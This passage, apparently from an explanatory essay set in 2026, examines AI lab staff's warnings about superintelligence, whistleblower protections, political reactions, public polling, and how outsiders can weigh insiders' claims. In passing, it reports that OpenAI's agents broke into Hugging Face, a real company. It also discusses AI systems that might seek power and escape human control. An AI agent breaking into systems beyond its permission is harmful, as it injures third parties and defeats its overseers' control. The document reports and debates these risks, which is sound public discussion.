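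Being hard to replace helped staff much less when they asked for something expensive. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team that would work on controlling superintelligence. Its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, were among the hardest researchers anywhere to replace. When Leike resigned ten months later, he said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

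| Case | What staff did | What they asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Thousands signed, about a dozen resigned | The end of one military contract | Google agreed, then dropped its wider promise in 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Over 90% threatened to leave | The chief executive's return | OpenAI agreed within days |
| OpenAI, early 2024 | Two leading researchers argued for resources, then left | Much more computing power for safety | OpenAI dissolved their team |
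| OpenAI, May 2024 | One refused to sign, others spoke to the press | Freedom to criticise | OpenAI agreed within days |

Four cases are not many, but companies seem to give way when most of the staff are united or when they can grant the request without giving up much. Halting the training of frontier models would mean giving up a great deal, and no campaign for caution has come close to the unity of November 2023. Only about 4% of OpenAI's staff signed the July letter, which asked for much less than a halt.

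Hirschman also described how an organization can tolerate dissent without acting on it. Some officials in Lyndon Johnson's government opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone could predict and therefore discount. Each of them could also believe that his leaving would make things even worse, so resigning became harder as the situation deteriorated. Evan Hubinger may be in a similar position, since he was still Anthropic's alignment lead in November, two months after his blunt public warning. That is a good sign for freedom of speech at the company, but it would be more reassuring if outsiders could point to a decision that his warning changed. Anthropic's delay to a training run might be one, though nobody has said publicly whether staff caused it.

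The essay ends by predicting that researchers' power will grow as AI becomes more powerful. That power could well shrink if the labs automate AI research, because a company whose models can do a scarce researcher's work loses less when that researcher resigns. If employees' influence depends on the threat that they will quit, frightened staff may have more influence now than they will in a few years.

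### What the law protects

The people who signed the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover reports of illegal activity, but many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. An employee who thought a model might kill millions of people could therefore have no illegal activity to report.

California partly closed this gap with SB 53, whose whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026. They protect staff who have reasonable cause to believe their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. Staff may report the danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The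 largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

These rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include many alignment researchers, but perhaps not someone like Coxon, who worked on pretraining. The rules don't cover posts on X or conversations with reporters. They don't list private evaluators such as METR among the people staff can report to, so they probably wouldn't have helped Korbak, even if everything he says is correct. A general fear that superintelligence will go badly might also be too vague to count as a specific danger.

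There is no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. A federal law that overrode SB 53 could leave staff with less protection unless it included its own whistleblower rules. The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Anthropic's listing in November gave its staff another protection. Federal law bars public companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so an employee who thought Anthropic was misleading investors about the danger of its models could report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI had not yet listed its shares. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the same agency that the company's agreements discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

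The law currently protects some reports to officials and managers much better than it protects conversations with outside experts. An OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list and wants to tell Apollo's assessors about a problem with a model must expect the company to hear about it first.

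## How does their fear affect the public and governments?

By the afternoon after Jacob Coxon resigned, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to VandeHei and Allen's *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, renewed his push for a bill requiring a "kill switch" in the most powerful models. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

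Democrats made most of these calls, but some Republicans joined them. Ted Cruz of Texas, who usually argues for beating China in the AI race, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session of Congress. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from lab staff. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and the European Commission wanted global rules.

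### "Hoax" and "doom loop"

The Trump administration had dismissed such fears. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. In July 2026, Donald Trump briefly sounded more open to these fears. After the Hugging Face break-in, he floated further controls on AI development, according to Semafor.

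In September Trump went back to dismissing the fear. When reporters asked on the 10th whether he had concerns about extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any." He worried instead about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Four days later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that he also called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies that wanted to slow down should do so themselves, without a law. Republican Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he too wanted the industry to take the lead in regulating itself.

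Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said people could easily get caught up in a "doom loop". He expected the free market and cooperation between industry and government to limit the harm. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (2026) notes that the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company.

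David Sacks first demanded that Coxon's claims be investigated before Anthropic's share offering went ahead. Within a week he suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). In October Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Dario Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*).

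Critics on the left were suspicious too. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because the companies are spending money so fast. Wimbish and Dayen also ask why lawmakers should panic when they could use existing laws.

### What governments had done by December

Congress had passed no new law on catastrophic AI risk by early December. When Coxon resigned, the House had only a few working days left before the midterm elections. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported at the end of September that the Senate talks had stalled.

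The White House acted without Congress on 29 September, when Trump met technology executives and signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The executives signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). At the event, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

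The new name makes the debate harder to follow. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people, but the federal term now also covers software that sorts mail. Anyone who writes a bill to ban superintelligence will have to define the word carefully.

In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This demand suggests that the administration doesn't think the whole subject is a hoax, but it may want auditors because it fears hacking, without believing that AI might kill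 everyone.

Congress was seriously discussing three bills by then. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced AI, and would let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test the models | What sets it apart | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start only after 18 months |
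| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before each release | No Republican sponsor |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | It is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards | Its original Republican co-sponsor has not formally joined |

The insiders' influence is clearest in the SAFE draft. It would let officials require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. Such research is the feedback loop Paul Christiano warned about, and the July letter aimed to limit its speed. A few months before the draft, hardly anyone in Congress was proposing such a rule. The warnings were only one cause of the change, since OpenAI's agents had also broken into a real company and AI had become an issue in the midterm elections.

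### Two ways to hear "10%"

Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade did much to spread the alarm. Lab staff may use such a number to express uncertainty, but Axios observes that outsiders compare it with the risks they accept from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

If 10% of planes crashed, about 10,000 would crash every day, because airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights daily. Nobody can work out a rate like this for superintelligence, because nobody has built one. A researcher might instead reach 10% by judging that there is a one in five chance that current training methods produce systems that seek power, and an even chance that people fail to stop them if they do. A single good experiment might lower her estimate to almost nothing by persuading her that the methods are safe, or raise it to 50% by persuading her that they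 produce power-seeking systems, whereas one more safe landing would barely change an airline's estimate of its crash rate.

The public has therefore misunderstood where the 10% figure comes from, but it isn't wrong to find it unacceptable. Passengers would also get off a plane if its engineers said they had no idea whether the wings would hold. Drug regulators count ignorance against a new medicine too, since the manufacturer has to show that it is safe. Unlike a crash rate, the researchers' uncertainty can be reduced by more research, which makes waiting more valuable. Even if the 10% only expresses uncertainty, as a lab employee might say to reassure people, that uncertainty is a good reason to ask for a delay.

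Some patients accept a drug with a 10% chance of killing them if they would otherwise die. Amodei's hopes for curing disease are an argument of this kind. But a patient decides for herself, whereas the labs are deciding for everybody, including healthy people.

### What the public worries about

Lichtenberg reports that Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, and Coxon's passed 100 million within days.

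By September, many Americans already disliked the industry for other reasons. In February and March, opponents of data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, became a majority for the first time. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year.

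Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, so Coxon's 100 million views are no evidence that he is right. Nor do they show that people believed him, since someone fighting a data centre near their home may share his post because it helps the campaign.

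Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who describes AI as a "normal technology", had explained public opposition in similar terms three weeks before Coxon resigned. In his view, "many different kinds of anxieties" have merged into one general opposition to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Princeton’s ‘AI Snake Oil’ author says the real fear isn’t thinking machines*, gives his list:

- losing jobs
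- powerful technology companies that people distrust
- the influence of billionaires
- damage to the environment
- AI's effects on social life
- among the young, not knowing which skills will still be worth having

The list does not include extinction. Narayanan also says the same technology can please one profession and alienate another. A programmer works with AI step by step, testing and correcting what it produces, while an artist sees AI turn a sentence into a finished picture and feels that the part that mattered was skipped.

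If he is right, companies cannot win the public over by addressing only one fear. Cheaper electricity would not help an illustrator who has lost her clients, and a convincing plan for aligning superintelligence would do little for her or for people who live near a data centre. Politicians can gain by appealing to several fears at once. Sanders has proposed both a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, so people can support him without agreeing about what is wrong with AI.

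Lab staff share some of these worries. Jasmine Sun found that researchers widely expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers. The public may have expected job losses before many experts did. In a comparison the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, against 39% of AI experts. Those experts came from universities as well as companies, and they answered in 2024, when the models were much weaker.

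Insiders and the public both worry about concentrated power too, but from different positions. Jakub Pachocki is afraid of what a few people with a large computer could do, and much of the public sees him as one of those people. Insiders hardly mention electricity bills in their warnings. According to VandeHei and Allen, the labs do worry about data centres, but mainly because public anger could make them lose control of the politics.

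### Do people believe the warnings?

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 91% wanted the country to set safety guardrails. A poll for Transformer, an AI newsletter, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

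These results don't show whether people believe the warnings. Some people may distrust Amodei because they think he exaggerates the danger to sell his product, while others may believe him and distrust him because he keeps building AI. Both groups could want strict rules, so support for regulation doesn't show whether people believe the warnings either. A pollster could distinguish these groups by asking whether company leaders make AI sound more dangerous than they think it is, less dangerous, or about as dangerous.

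VandeHei and Allen write that when a lab warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to move faster, critics see either hypocrisy or marketing. People who use a chatbot to tidy up emails also have little reason to think it could end the world. Sun's interviewer at 80,000 Hours remarked that gloom is so common among AI company leaders that outsiders take it for marketing. More warnings of the same kind are unlikely to change these outsiders' minds.

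### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

Many critics of the labs say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others headlines about immediate problems, such as bias, or about AI's benefits. They then asked all the participants how much various dangers concerned them.

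The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. The sample was so large that the researchers would probably have noticed even a modest drop in concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about those harms throughout, which fits Narayanan's list.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, which holds that people can only worry so much and that fear of extinction from AI leaves no room for other concerns. But the participants answered right after reading a few headlines, so the experiments can't show how months of alarming coverage would affect people. They also took place before the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news.

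They also measured opinion, while some critics are more concerned with how governments spend their time. A citizen can worry about both bias and extinction, but a committee has limited staff and can hold only so many hearings. One senior Democrat told Solender that "it would be a waste" to have staff learn about AI in depth if a special committee could do that for them. In an office like that, each new subject takes staff time away from the others. Companies may also find it easier to discuss a future catastrophe with lawmakers than to defend what they have already done.

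The little evidence from the autumn of 2026 doesn't favour the critics. In the week after Coxon's warning, the bill Johnson planned to bring to a vote was about data centres. The AI bills waiting in committee in December covered copyright and child protection as well as kill switches. But Congress passed so little of anything that a delay caused by talk of extinction would be hard to detect. If lawmakers hold fewer hearings on bias, fraud or working conditions in 2027 than in 2025, the critics will have a better case.

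### What should make an outsider listen?

Anyone can sign a statement or tell a committee that they want to be regulated. Economists call such statements "cheap signals" because an insincere person can make them as easily as a sincere one. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that Sam Altman called regulation "essential" at a congressional hearing in 2023, then lobbied against a minor safety provision fifteen months later.

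Coxon's resignation was stronger evidence that his fear was sincere, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by pushing up the company's valuation. A listener might still suspect that he wanted fame, though that is a weaker motive for someone who could have become rich by keeping quiet.

To see how much a speaker's interests should matter, suppose that 50 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous. A listener who knows nothing else about one of them should put the chance that it is dangerous at 5%. Suppose also that employees who must give up their shares to speak out warn about 10 of the dangerous technologies and 38 of the safe ones. Since 10 of their 48 warnings are right, hearing one should raise the listener's estimate to about 21%.

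Chief executives who profit when their product sounds powerful warn more readily. They warn about 40 of the dangerous technologies and 570 of the safe ones, so only 40 of their 610 warnings are correct. A listener who learns that a warning came from one of these executives should lower their estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous from 21% to about 7%. The warning is still slightly more informative than silence. The same reasoning applies to people who play down the danger. If an official would call it a hoax whatever the facts were, his saying so should hardly change anyone's estimate.

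In real life, nobody knows these frequencies. People who gave up their shares are not always right, and experts with no shares in the labs disagree with one another. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction was "not unreasonable", while the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, knows of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. A sacrifice shows that a person is sincere, but it doesn't make a far-fetched claim likely, and some listeners trust a person less for making such a claim. The same senior Democrat said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

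It is less obvious whether a warning counts for more when the speaker stays in the job. Hubinger still had an income and a reputation to protect, and he embarrassed his employer weeks before its share offering by saying that it had no plan for controlling superintelligence. People rarely invent things that make their own company look bad. He also still sees the newest models, while Coxon's knowledge gets more outdated every month. But a person who stays invites the question that VandeHei and Allen think most Americans would ask, which is why he is racing to build the technology.

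Outsiders need less trust in a speaker when they can check his claims. Nobody can check a prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030 in time for the answer to be useful. But outsiders could check OpenAI's admission that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, because the victim had already reported the attack to the police. Hubinger's statement about the missing plan is somewhere in between, since Anthropic could publish a plan and let other researchers look for flaws. A lab that wants the public to take its fears seriously would do better to publish the test results that frightened its staff than to give another percentage for the risk. The auditors whom the labs must hire by 31 December could help, if they are free to say what they find.
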